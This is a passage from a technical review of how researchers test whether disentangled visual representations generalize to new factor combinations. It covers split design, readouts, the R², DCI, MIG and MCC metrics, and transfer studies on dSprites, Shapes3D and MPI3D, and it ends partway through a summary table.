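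To study that second difference, Camposampiero and colleagues propose the compositional similarity index, c. The evaluator reserves some values of every factor and trains only on images with at most c reserved values. With three factors, such as shape, size and hue, and c = 2, the test contains only images in which all three values are reserved. With c = 1, it contains every image with two or three reserved values, and an image with three reserved values shares at most one value with any training image. With c = 0, the model never sees a reserved value in training, so the test measures extrapolation. Even when they kept the amount and variety of training data fixed, accuracy fell in most cases as c fell. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* grades novelty in a similar way.

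The 2025 paper sorts 240 combinations of colour, shape and size from Shapes3D into levels. It tests separately on images that differ from the training set in one factor and on images that differ in two.

By this measure, the recombination tests of Schott and colleagues are at the easy end, since every test image differs from some training image in only one factor. The tests also differ between image sets. In MPI3D, the test images contain new pairs of joint positions. In dSprites, the training images include every pair of values, and only the combination of rotation, horizontal position and vertical position is new. In Shapes3D, they include every set of three values, and only combinations of four are new. This may be another reason models do better on new combinations in Shapes3D, besides the colours at fixed pixels.

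The index counts matching values but doesn't measure how far apart the others are. When it is counted over all five factors of dSprites, the small ellipses and the squares on the right get the same index because both have a training image that matches them in four factors, even though one test is much harder than the other.

The training share is easy to misreport. Schott and colleagues state that they train on about 30 percent of the images, which matches their lists of held-out values. But the column headings in their summary table are swapped, so the table appears to give about 70 percent for training. Uselis and colleagues (2026) describe Schott and colleagues' design as random samples covering 70 percent of all combinations.

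### Changing one factor at a time

In another design, the evaluator trains the model with every nuisance factor fixed at a baseline value, then measures the score with one factor changed at a time and the rest at baseline.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action so that an agent can plan. Some of the paper's models are object-centric, meaning they represent each object separately. In one task, the agent is a blue disc that must push a grey T-shaped block to a target position on a white background. The models train only on this rendering. The tests change the colour, size or shape of the agent or the block, change the colour of the goal or the background, or add a distracting object.

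Changing one factor at a time requires far fewer test conditions than a full grid. The nine factors have 24 changed values between them, so the evaluator needs 24 conditions plus the baseline, whereas a full grid would have 110,592. The results are also easier to interpret because only one factor has changed. However, that factor is not always irrelevant to the task. Every model failed when the shape of an object changed, but as Nazirjonov and colleagues point out, a new shape also changes how the objects push against each other.

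Training includes only one value of each factor, so the design cannot test new combinations of familiar values. The scores also depend on the baseline. For example, one of the changed backgrounds is blue, which could hide the blue agent if the shades are close but might cause no trouble with a red agent.

The design also doesn't test interactions between factors. A model may handle a black agent on white and a blue agent on black, but no test shows it a black agent on black. That case is extreme because the agent would be invisible, but milder interactions can matter too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured interactions in a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. When they made one change at a time, the model's success rate fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 percent with a different camera view and to 76.7 percent with image noise.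 If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both changes should be 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1, or about 47 percent.

To compare such predictions with measurements, Fei and colleagues define a gap for each pair of changes. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their gap is a covariance, and some algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

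s₁₁ / s₀₀ < (s₁₀ / s₀₀) × (s₀₁ / s₀₀),

that is, when the two changes together do more damage than independence predicts. They ran 2,000 trials for each condition and found consistently negative gaps. One-at-a-time scores would therefore have made this model look more robust than it was.

Interactions can also change which model looks best. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), another benchmark for robot models, reports that their robustness rankings vary between combinations of changes. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that applies every change at once. This requires only one extra condition and catches interactions, but a low score does not show which factors caused it. Testing pairs is a useful compromise. For the block-pushing task, testing every pair of changed values from different factors would take 255 conditions, about ten times as many as the single changes but still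 a tiny part of the grid.

### What to report about a split

Other researchers can repeat a split if the evaluator reports:

- **The held-out values, as positions in the dataset's own list.** Montero and colleagues leave out squares with "scale" above 0.5 in one variant. The sizes in dSprites run from 0.5 to 1, so this means five of the six, but it would mean three if they had rescaled the sizes to run from 0 to 1.
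- **The rule for combining them.** One held-out value may be enough to put an image in the test, or the image may need several together.
- **The number of training and test images.** Counts are harder to swap by accident than percentages, and readers can check them by multiplication.
- **What is new in the test.** This could be a single value, a pair or a larger combination. The distance to the nearest training image belongs here too, along with any symmetry that creates near-copies.
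- **The treatment of unlabelled factors.** Readers need to know which values they take and whether they vary in the same way in training and test.
- **How the evaluator chose the final model.** Uselis and colleagues, in the 2025 study, deliberately pick the training checkpoint with the best test score, to give each model its best chance. Camposampiero and colleagues choose with a held-out tenth of the training data, so the test images play no part.
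- **A file that lists every training image.** Montero and colleagues describe their narrow cell as small ellipses at 120 to 240 degrees in one place and as large ellipses below 120 degrees in another. With such a file, a reader could tell which ones they left out.

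## Reading out the factors and scoring the result

Once the split is fixed, the evaluator trains a model, collects its predictions for the test images and computes a score from the errors. Studies differ in how they do each step, so scores with the same name are not always comparable.

### Freezing the encoder or training the whole network

Schott and colleagues train the encoder and the readout separately for the β-VAE and three methods that learn from pairs of related images. They first train each encoder, which turns an image into 10 numbers, for 500,000 steps without factor labels. They then freeze the encoder and train a small neural network as the readout.

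Ordinary image-recognition networks learn the whole mapping from image to factors, so every prediction error adjusts the encoder as well as the readout. Networks pretrained on photographs get a new last layer, and then all their weights are trained for another 50,000 steps. Freezing everything except the new layer gave consistently worse results.

If a frozen encoder has discarded a factor, a readout trained on the labels cannot recover it. An encoder trained with the labels is more likely to keep the factors, but it can also learn shortcuts from the training pairings, such as the rule "square outline and blue". So when a network trained to predict the factors directly from images beats a disentangled encoder with a separate readout, the reason may be that its encoder was trained with the labels, rather than the form of the representation.

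When the encoder is frozen, the pairings held out for testing should be left out of both its training and the readout's, as in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023). If the encoder had seen red squares, even without labels, the test would show only whether the readout can handle a new pairing.

### Linear and nonlinear readouts

A linear readout can only take a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A nonlinear one, usually a small neural network, can also multiply or compare them, so it can use information that a linear readout misses. For β-VAEs on dSprites, Mahon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 46.2 percent with a linear readout and 89.4 percent with a nonlinear one.

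The extra flexibility of a nonlinear readout is a drawback in a recombination test, because the training pictures may not determine which rule it learns. The entangled encoder from the hearts and squares example outputs colour, c, and the product c × s. A nonlinear readout can recover shape by multiplying the two numbers, because c × c × s = s. But it could instead learn the linear rule that calls the red square a heart, since that rule also fits all three training pictures.

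Mahon and colleagues worried that a nonlinear readout might mix two factors that the encoder had kept apart. They repeated their tests with a linear readout, which mostly did even worse on new pairings, and concluded that the nonlinear readout had not caused the poor results. The evidence for this is weak, because the linear readout also did much worse on familiar pairings.

Schott and colleagues checked their nonlinear readout more directly by training it on the true factor values instead of a representation, and then on the same values with the signs flipped. It scored an R² of at least 0.996 on every split of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, so this readout transfers when each factor has its own number. They point out that the check does not cover representations that mix the factors or stretch them unevenly.

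Instead of choosing one readout, an evaluator can try several. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, train a series of readouts of increasing capacity, for example decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the test error against capacity. From this curve they calculate a score for how easily a readout can use the representation:

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

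A is the area between the curve and the lowest error achieved with the representation. The denominator is the area of a triangle. Here κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the error from guessing and ℓ_best is the lowest possible error. E is 1 if the simplest readout does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows.

Across 30 representations of MPI3D, E had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of linear readouts on simple tasks derived from the factors. This is less impressive than it looks, because one of the points on the curve is the performance of a linear readout on the same factors. The tasks also used the same mix of factor values in training and test, so the result does not show that E predicts transfer.

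### Training the readout on every combination

An evaluator can also check whether the representation contains the factor by training the readout on all combinations, including the held-out ones, and testing it on other images of the same combinations. Uselis and colleagues call the result decodability in their 2025 study.

Decodability does not show whether a readout trained only on the seen combinations would find the factor in the others. With the entangled encoder, a nonlinear readout trained on all four pictures can classify all four correctly, so shape is fully decodable. But a readout trained without the red square may still classify it as a heart.

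*Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) found a similar gap in representations of skin-lesion images. Disentanglement training changed how the representations arranged the images. A trained readout could still recover the relevant information, but seven of eight formulas for estimating a prediction's reliability largely failed to reflect the change.

### Scoring one factor

For a numerical factor j, Schott and colleagues calculate

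R²ⱼ = 1 − MSEⱼ / σⱼ²,

where MSEⱼ is the average squared error on the test images and σⱼ² is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. The score has no lower limit.

Suppose a factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator trains on the lower half and tests on the upper half. The variance over the whole range is 1/12, or 0.083, and the training mean is 0.25. The table gives the scores of five possible models.

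| Prediction on the upper half | MSE | R² | R² with negatives clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true value, y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.25 | 0.271 | −2.25 | 0 |
| The mirror image, 1 − y | 0.333 | −3 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the test values average 0.75, which is 0.5 away from the prediction. The mean squared error is therefore 0.5² plus the variance of the test values (0.5²/12, or 0.021), which comes to 0.271. Dividing by 0.083 gives 3.25, so the score is 1 − 3.25 = −2.25.

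The last column follows Schott and colleagues, who set negative scores to 0 in their plots and list the original values in an appendix. This clipping gives three very different models the same score of 0. One always predicts 0.5, the edge of the training range, another always predicts 0.25, the training mean, and the mirror-image model predicts lower values as the true value rises. Clipping also affects averages. If one factor scores 1 and another −2.25, clipping each score first gives an average of 0.5, while averaging first gives −0.625, which is then clipped to 0.

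A model can also get a positive score while ignoring the image. One that always answers 0.75 scores 0.75, because σ² is the variance over the whole dataset and the test values are all in the upper half of the range. If the denominator were the variance of the test values, this model would score 0 and the one that always answers 0.5 would score −3. An evaluator should state which variance the formula uses.

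Squared error also works badly for some factors. Schott and colleagues number the shapes in dSprites 0, 1 and 2 and score them like sizes, so mistaking shape 0 for shape 2 adds four times as much error as mistaking it for shape 1. Angles that span a full turn have a similar problem, because predicting 1 degree when the true angle is 359 counts as almost the largest possible error.

Accuracy works better for categories. Mahon and colleagues adjust it for guessing with max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)), where a is the accuracy and r is the accuracy expected by chance. With three equally common shapes, a readout that guesses is right a third of the time and scores 0. A readout that has learned never to predict "square" for small objects gets every small square wrong, so its score on them is clipped from −0.5 to 0. The raw accuracies, 1/3 and 0, distinguish the two cases.

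### Scoring familiar and unfamiliar factors separately

In an interpolation or extrapolation test, an image can have a new value for one factor and familiar values for the rest. Suppose only the size is new in a test on dSprites. A model that predicts the other four factors perfectly and scores −2.25 on size has an average R² of 0.35. A model that scores 0.35 on every factor has the same average, although it makes errors on all five factors instead of only on size.

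For test images in which exactly one factor has a new value, Schott and colleagues separately average the scores for factors with new values and for factors with familiar values. They call a model modular if it still gets the factors with familiar values right.

A low score on a familiar factor can also come from the images. In MPI3D, a new camera height changes where the tip of the arm appears in the picture, which may make the object's colour or the arm's position harder to read even though those values are familiar.

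In a recombination test every value is familiar, so this division does not apply. The evaluator can instead score each factor in the new pairing and count the images where both answers are right. This joint accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy for either factor, which gives a simple check for mistakes. For β-VAEs on randomly divided dSprites images, Mahon and colleagues list 82.35 for shape, 66.24 for size and 89.44 for both, which is impossible even after allowing for the adjustment for guessing. The 89.44 matches the average over all five factors that they give elsewhere.

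### Measuring the pull towards the training mean

A negative R² shows that the predictions are far off, but not in which direction. Schott and colleagues compare each prediction f(x) with the true value y and the training mean ȳ:

r = |f(x) − ȳ| / |y − ȳ|.

A correct prediction gives r = 1, and a prediction equal to the training mean gives r = 0. In the example, if the true value is 1 and the model predicts 0.5, then r = 0.25/0.75, or one third. Most measured values of r for factors beyond the training range were below 1, so the predictions were usually closer to the training mean than the true values were.

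They also take this as a sign that the models tend to predict values within the training range, but r < 1 alone does not show that. If the true value is 1 and the model predicts 0.925, r is 0.9, even though the prediction is far beyond the training limit of 0.5. Comparing each prediction with the edge of the training range would test the claim.

The absolute values also hide which side of the mean an answer is on. If the true value is 1, answers of 0.5 and 0 both give r = 1/3, although 0 is on the wrong side. Without the absolute values, the ratios would be 1/3 and −1/3, so a mirror-image model would be easy to recognise.

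### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

During training, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to evaluate. In their 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the best test score, which they call oracle selection. This method uses information that nobody would have when applying the model to a new pairing in practice. For pretrained models, they also choose the best of three kinds of readout.

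Their aim is to give each model its best chance, and if a model fails even with this help, the failure is more convincing.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy makes a success less convincing. Suppose a model has stopped improving and its test accuracy fluctuates around 50 percent across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the fluctuations are independent, the best of 20 checkpoints will average about 55.6 percent. The gain is larger for a model that fluctuates more or has more saved checkpoints, so choosing this way can change how two models rank.

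To get a fair estimate, an evaluator can use half of the unseen pairings to choose the checkpoint and report the score on the other half. Reporting the last checkpoint's score too takes no extra work and shows how much the choice of checkpoint affected the result.

Schott and colleagues train for a fixed number of steps and choose the settings of their disentanglement methods by a disentanglement score on the training images, which avoids using the test images. The score still uses factor labels, so the resulting encoders are not fully unsupervised.

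### Scoring disentanglement with DCI

R² and accuracy measure predictions. Testing whether disentanglement helps transfer also requires scoring the representation itself. Two common choices are DCI and the mutual information gap. Both appear in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, in which Gondal and colleagues compare 270 models.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers often call each number in a representation a latent. In Eastwood and colleagues' method, the evaluator trains a readout to predict every factor and records how much each latent contributes. This gives a table of importances Aᵢⱼ, one for each latent i and factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1.

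Disentanglement measures whether each latent serves only one factor. For latent i, the evaluator divides its importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢₖ and calculates

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ,

where K is the number of factors. The sum is minus the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average in which latents with more total importance count for more.

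Take two latents and two factors. Each latent has an importance of 0.9 for one factor and 0.1 for the other:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469,

so D = 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. The score falls steeply when a little of another factor mixes in. A split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.92, while 0.7 and 0.3 gives only 0.12. A D of about 0.5 can therefore describe a representation in which the factors are mostly separate.

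Completeness, C, applies the same formula to the importances for each factor, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm. C is 1 if each factor depends on a single latent. If a representation holds two copies of each of two factors and the readout uses both copies equally, D is 1 but C is 0.5. Informativeness is 1 minus the readout's prediction error.

D depends heavily on the readout and on the measure of importance, so scores from different readouts are not comparable. Eastwood and colleagues calculated D for the raw pixels of MPI3D photographs and got 0.22 with a small neural network and 0.84 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Raw pixels are not disentangled in any useful sense, but they scored far higher than a β-VAE, which got 0.39 with the same kind of forest. This may be because a forest with thousands of pixels to choose from relies on different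 pixels for different factors.

### The mutual information gap

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG, which requires no readout. The mutual information between a latent z and a factor v measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about v. It is I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z), where H(v) is the entropy of the factor and H(v|z) is the entropy that remains once the latent is known.

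*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) calculates the MIG from the mutual information between every latent and every factor. For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides the difference by the factor's entropy, then averages the results over all factors. The MIG is 1 if each factor has one latent that determines it and no other latent that is informative about it on its own.

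The estimate depends on some practical choices. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorts each latent's values for 10,000 images into 20 bins. It also uses the mean that the encoder outputs for each image, whereas the original version uses randomly drawn values. Scores from the two versions may therefore differ.

The MIG also depends on which images the evaluator uses. Suppose the encoder outputs colour and shape separately, and the evaluator calculates the MIG on the three training pictures (red heart, blue heart and blue square). Colour and shape are correlated in these pictures, because every square is blue. The entropy of each factor is 0.918 bits and the mutual information between them is 0.252 bits, so the MIG is (0.918 − 0.252)/0.918, or 0.73, even though the representation is perfectly disentangled. On all four pictures it is 1. An evaluator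 should therefore calculate disentanglement scores on the full grid, even if the encoder trained on only part of it.

Another weakness is that the MIG can be large when a strong penalty forces all the factors into a single latent, as *FAVAE* (2019) reports. With the hearts and squares, a latent equal to 2c + s takes a different value for each picture, so it determines both colour and shape. If the other latent is noise, the gap is 1 for both factors.

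### Two flaws and two proposed remedies

Mahon and colleagues trace this weakness to a more general fault in most disentanglement scores, which match each factor with its most informative latent but allow the same latent to represent several factors. For example, when a VAE variant was trained on Shapes3D, this matching assigned both size and colour to the same latent.

They illustrate the effect with one latent that identifies colour and shape with 75 percent accuracy each and another that is pure noise. If the noisy latent changes to identify shape with 70 percent accuracy, the MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13. They argue that it should rise to reflect the second latent's partial progress towards representing shape. One could reply that the MIG is working as intended, since two latents now carry shape instead of one.

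The other flaw is that most scores measure latents one at a time, so they miss information that several latents hold jointly. In the entangled encoder, neither c nor c × s alone carries any information about shape, but together they determine it.

Their remedies begin by matching all the factors at once, with a different latent for each factor, so that the total mutual information is as high as possible. They then calculate two scores:

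- **Single-neuron classification** is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing, with which the matched latent alone identifies the factor.
- **Neuron knockout** is the fall in a nonlinear readout's accuracy when the evaluator removes the matched latent. A large fall means that the other latents don't contain the factor.

On Shapes3D, a nonlinear readout for β-VAEs had an average accuracy of 99.8 percent. Removing the matched latent lowered accuracy by only 8 points, so most of the information about each factor was also present in the other latents.

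The next table applies the definitions to five representations of the hearts and squares, with all four pictures equally common. For D and C, it assumes that the readout uses the simplest rule that fits and treats identical latents alike. The last column gives the result of a transfer test, in which a linear readout for shape is trained on three pictures and then classifies the red square. If several readouts fit the three pictures, the test uses the one with the smallest weights.

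| Representation | D | C | MIG | Single-neuron | Knockout | Red square correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (c, s) rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Two copies, (c, s, c, s) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| One latent for both, (2c + s, noise) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| One extra latent, (c, s, c × s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

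None of the five scores matches the last column. The rotated representation transfers perfectly but scores 0 on D, C and MIG. The representation with the extra latent scores perfectly on everything except knockout, but its readout gives the red square −1/3, which means "heart". The extra latent helps separate the training pictures, so the readout gives it some weight, and that weight causes the error on the new pairing. This representation scores 0 on knockout, but so do the two harmless copies.

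Real encoders may not produce such extreme cases, so Mahon and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy on new pairings. Across six methods and three datasets, single-neuron classification had a correlation of 0.85 with that accuracy, knockout 0.72, the MIG 0.57 and D 0.46. This is some evidence for their scores, but it comes from only 18 averages. Accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was always close to chance, so the six Shapes3D averages provide most of the variation. On those six alone, completeness (0.82) and the MIG (0.80) correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly as single-neuron classification (0.85).

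### How far the scores agree

More recent comparisons also show that the choice of score can decide which model looks best. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared VAEs on Shapes3D, using three random seeds per model. DIP-VAE-II came first by DCI (0.867) and by a score based on which latent varies least when one factor is fixed. The β-VAE came first by MIG (0.169) and by SAP, which calculates a similar gap from R² instead of mutual information.

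Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, looked for the causes of such disagreements. They built representations directly from known factors instead of training encoders, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. Besides D and R² from a readout, they tested the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations.

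Every metric failed in at least one common situation. When the factors were strongly correlated, the MCC was as high as 0.97 for a representation that mixed them all. The MCC was still 1 when a representation kept only one of ten independent factors, because it counts only matched pairs. R² from a readout fell roughly in proportion to the number of factors lost.

The number of latents also affects the scores, especially for pretrained models, which may have hundreds or thousands. For linearly mixed factors, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were just as mixed. When factors were stored as a sine and a cosine, a natural way to represent an angle, the MCC fell as the number of latents per factor grew, even though a readout could still recover every factor.

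Small samples can also inflate the MCC. With half as many latents as images, random numbers unrelated to the factors had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once there is more than about one latent for every ten images, as there is with 64 latents and 500 labelled images. They recommend scoring a random representation of the same size alongside the real one. R² stayed near 0 for random representations in all their tests.

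These experiments do not cover categorical factors such as shape, or encoders whose output is partly random, so the thresholds may differ for a VAE on dSprites. The random baseline is still easy to run there. In a transfer study, an evaluator can also calculate several disentanglement scores and check whether the conclusion about which models transfer better is the same under each.

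## Whether disentangled models transfer better

Four large-scale studies from 2019 to 2022 tested whether more disentangled representations transfer better. Their conclusions range from a clear benefit to none, but their tests also differ in how much was new. Some tests contained nothing new, some contained factor values that were new to the readout but not to the encoder, and the hardest contained values or combinations that were new to both. Across these tests, the results mostly agree that the benefit shrinks as more of the test data is new to the encoder.

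### When nothing in the test is new

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019) tests how quickly a model learns a new task, solving puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the model must pick it from six candidates. One to three factors stay constant along each row. For example, if every object in the first row is red and every object in the second is blue, the right answer has the same colour as the two images beside it. Each wrong answer breaks the pattern in at least one constant factor.

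The images came from Shapes3D and from a version of dSprites with added colours and no orientation. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders on them without labels (six VAE variants, six penalty strengths and five random seeds for each image set). For each encoder, they then trained ten networks to solve the puzzles from its representations. Each network trained on 3.2 million newly generated puzzles, in 100,000 batches of 32.

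The table shows the rank correlation between puzzle accuracy and three properties of the encoder at four points in training. The FactorVAE score measures how reliably the least-varying latent predicts which factor the evaluator held fixed. D is the disentanglement part of DCI. A negative correlation with reconstruction error means that accuracy tended to be higher with encoders that preserved the image better.

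| Image set | Property of the encoder | 32,000 puzzles | 160,000 | 640,000 | 3,200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites variant | FactorVAE score | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | D | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| | Reconstruction error | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| | D | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| | Reconstruction error | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

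Early in training, the FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By the end, reconstruction error was the better predictor. This makes sense because a network with enough examples can learn to separate mixed factors itself, but it cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues conclude that disentangled representations let a model learn from fewer examples, though "fewer" here can mean as many as 640,000 puzzles. The result doesn't concern transfer, because the encoders had trained on the full range of factor values and the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles.

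*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated this finding on the same Shapes3D puzzles, using encoders trained on pairs of related images. The benefit again appeared only when the puzzle-solving network had seen few examples. The paper ranked the encoders by training loss, which can serve as a proxy for disentanglement when encoders are trained this way.

It is less clear whether disentanglement itself causes the benefit. *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (Nai, Wen and colleagues) argues from experiments on several datasets that abstract visual reasoning does not require a separate latent for each factor. The 2019 results are compatible with this. On dSprites, puzzle accuracy correlated with how accurately decision trees could predict the factors from a representation (0.60 to 0.71 throughout training), so the benefit may depend on how easily a model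 can extract the factors. On Shapes3D, however, the correlations were weak, between 0.19 and 0.38.

### When only the readout meets new values

An encoder can train on unlabelled images of objects in every colour while the readout trains only on labelled images of red objects. Blue test objects are then new to the readout, although the encoder has already trained on images of blue objects. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) designed their experiments in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* around this distinction.

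Dittadi and colleagues' images show a robot finger with three joints and a cube in a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's two coordinates, its rotation and its hue. The full grid has 30⁵ × 10 × 12 combinations, or about 2.9 billion. The finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, which leaves about 1.52 billion possible combinations and makes some factors correlated. They rendered one million of these scenes and also took 1,809 photographs of the real apparatus, with labels for all seven factors.

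They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, using 108 settings with ten random seeds each. Half the models learned from single images and half from pairs of images that differed in one factor. Training on pairs is a form of weak supervision because the model is told that only one factor has changed, but not which. Only models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29 percent of them had a D above 0.99.

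All the encoders were trained on cubes in eight of the twelve hues. In one test, the readout was trained on red cubes and tested on the other seven hues. In two others, it was trained on four hues and tested on the other four, which lay either at the opposite end of the scale or in between. Dittadi and colleagues rescaled every factor to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute errors over all the factors except hue. The score therefore shows whether a colour missing from the readout's training data makes its predictions of the other factors worse.

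More disentangled encoders had lower errors in all three tests. The relationship was strong when the readout was a set of decision trees. It was mild for small neural networks, which transferred better only when disentanglement was very high. The most disentangled encoders had very low errors on the new hues, except on the in-between hues when the readout was a neural network.

The red-only test suggests why the type of readout matters. If one latent encodes only hue, it barely changes while the readout trains on red cubes. A decision tree gains almost nothing by splitting on that latent, so it doesn't use it, and its answers stay the same for a blue cube. A neural network still gives the latent some weight, which the training images do little to determine, so a blue cube can change the output. If the encoder mixes hue with position, a new hue changes the latents that the readout uses to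 infer position, and either type of readout can fail.

This setting is useful when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are scarce. But the encoder's training images must include every colour it will later encode, so the setting doesn't test the harder part of transfer, which is encoding new colours.

### When the encoder meets new values too

Dittadi and colleagues then tested the same encoders on the four hues missing from their training images, using readouts trained on all eight familiar hues. The link between disentanglement and error weakened but was still noticeable with decision trees. On the 1,809 photographs, the link was minor at best.

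The missing hues were 30, 60 and 90 degrees on the colour wheel, which lie between 0 and 120 degrees in the training data, and 240 degrees, which lies between 210 and 270. Disentanglement became less useful even though the new colours were within the range of the training hues.

Adding random noise to the training images, a much simpler change, had a larger effect. Half of the encoders were trained this way. The noise made no difference when the test values were new only to the readout, but it clearly lowered the errors when they were new to the encoder too. When the encoders had been trained with noise, the readouts located the cube in the photographs with an average error below 5 percent of its range along each axis. An evaluator comparing disentangled and entangled encoders should therefore make sure that both were trained with the same noise, because a difference in noise could easily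 hide or imitate an effect of disentanglement.

Schott and colleagues used shifted splits, in which the test images always include something the encoder did not see in training. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including four disentanglement methods, ordinary networks trained directly on the factor labels, and pretrained networks. Some of the ordinary networks had built-in assumptions about position or rotation that might have helped with new values.

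Every type of model scored lower on recombination, interpolation and extrapolation than on random splits, and the drop was largest on the photographs in MPI3D. Models still did fairly well on recombination and interpolation on Shapes3D, and their scores on these two tests fell only slightly on CelebGlow. They had difficulty with extrapolation on every dataset.

When only one factor had a new value, the models still predicted the other factors nearly as well as in a random split, though accuracy varied more between models. Most of the error was in predicting the new value, which the models placed too close to the training mean. This helps reconcile the two studies. Dittadi and colleagues leave the factor with the new value out of their score, so their errors can be low even if the model cannot identify a new colour. Schott and colleagues include it in their main scores, where it lowers the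 average.

The models also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, any two models' predictions for values beyond the training range had a correlation of at least 0.57. The predictions' correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower, so the models tended to predict lower values as the true ones rose. The circular hues may explain part of this on Shapes3D, because a model that relies on similarity will predict a low value for a hue whose true value is high. The joint angles in MPI3D cover only a half turn, though, so the negative correlation there needs another explanation.

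Disentanglement did not prevent these failures. The four disentanglement methods, each with a readout, scored lower on the shifted splits than networks trained directly on the labels.

### Rebuilding the missing images

Montero and colleagues tested whether models could draw the missing combinations, instead of naming their factors. They compared an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths. A FactorVAE adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the latents. They trained each of these six models with three random seeds and reported the most disentangled copy of each. This selection favours disentanglement, which makes a negative result more convincing.

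On both dSprites and Shapes3D, all six models passed the narrow test and failed the whole-range one. They also failed at extrapolation, for example when the dSprites training images contained no shape in the right half. The degree of disentanglement did not affect which tests a model passed.

Disentanglement did change how the models failed. When shown a square on the right, where squares had been left out of training, entangled models tended to draw a blurred blob in the correct place. More disentangled models drew a sharper but wrong shape, usually the most similar one they had seen on the right. Averaging the error over pixels can give the blob a better score, even though it doesn't look like any shape.

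Since none of the trained encoders was perfectly disentangled, Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a lower average error than the full models, but it still failed to draw the held-out combinations. Perfectly separated inputs were therefore not enough for this task, and the failure must lie in how the decoder combines the factors.

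Learning to copy an image might not push a model to separate the factors enough, so they tried a task that requires separating them. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. Training on this task made the model highly disentangled even with β at 1, though with a larger β it could not learn the task at all. The table gives its disentanglement score and its reconstruction error, for which lower is better.

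| Images left out of training | Disentanglement | Error, training | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cell | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Values beyond the range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The error rose about sevenfold for the whole-range test and about six-hundredfold for extrapolation. In the narrow test it was lower than in training, probably because the missing ellipses are the smallest ones and have few edge pixels to get wrong. Comparing errors between sets of images is therefore risky, and an evaluator should also look at the drawings or run a separately trained shape classifier on them.

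An encoder might correctly encode a square on the right even though its decoder cannot draw one there, so these results do not show that the encoders encoded the missing images incorrectly. Schott and colleagues make a similar point, describing the study as a test of the decoder and their own as a test of the encoder. A robot that only has to locate an object can use the encoder alone.

### How the results fit together

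The next table arranges the tests by how much was new to the encoder.

| Test | New to the encoder | New to the readout | Model's task | Link with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | nothing | nothing | choose the missing image | strong early in training, then fades |
| Robot finger, familiar hues | nothing | hue | predict the other factors | strong with trees, mild with networks |
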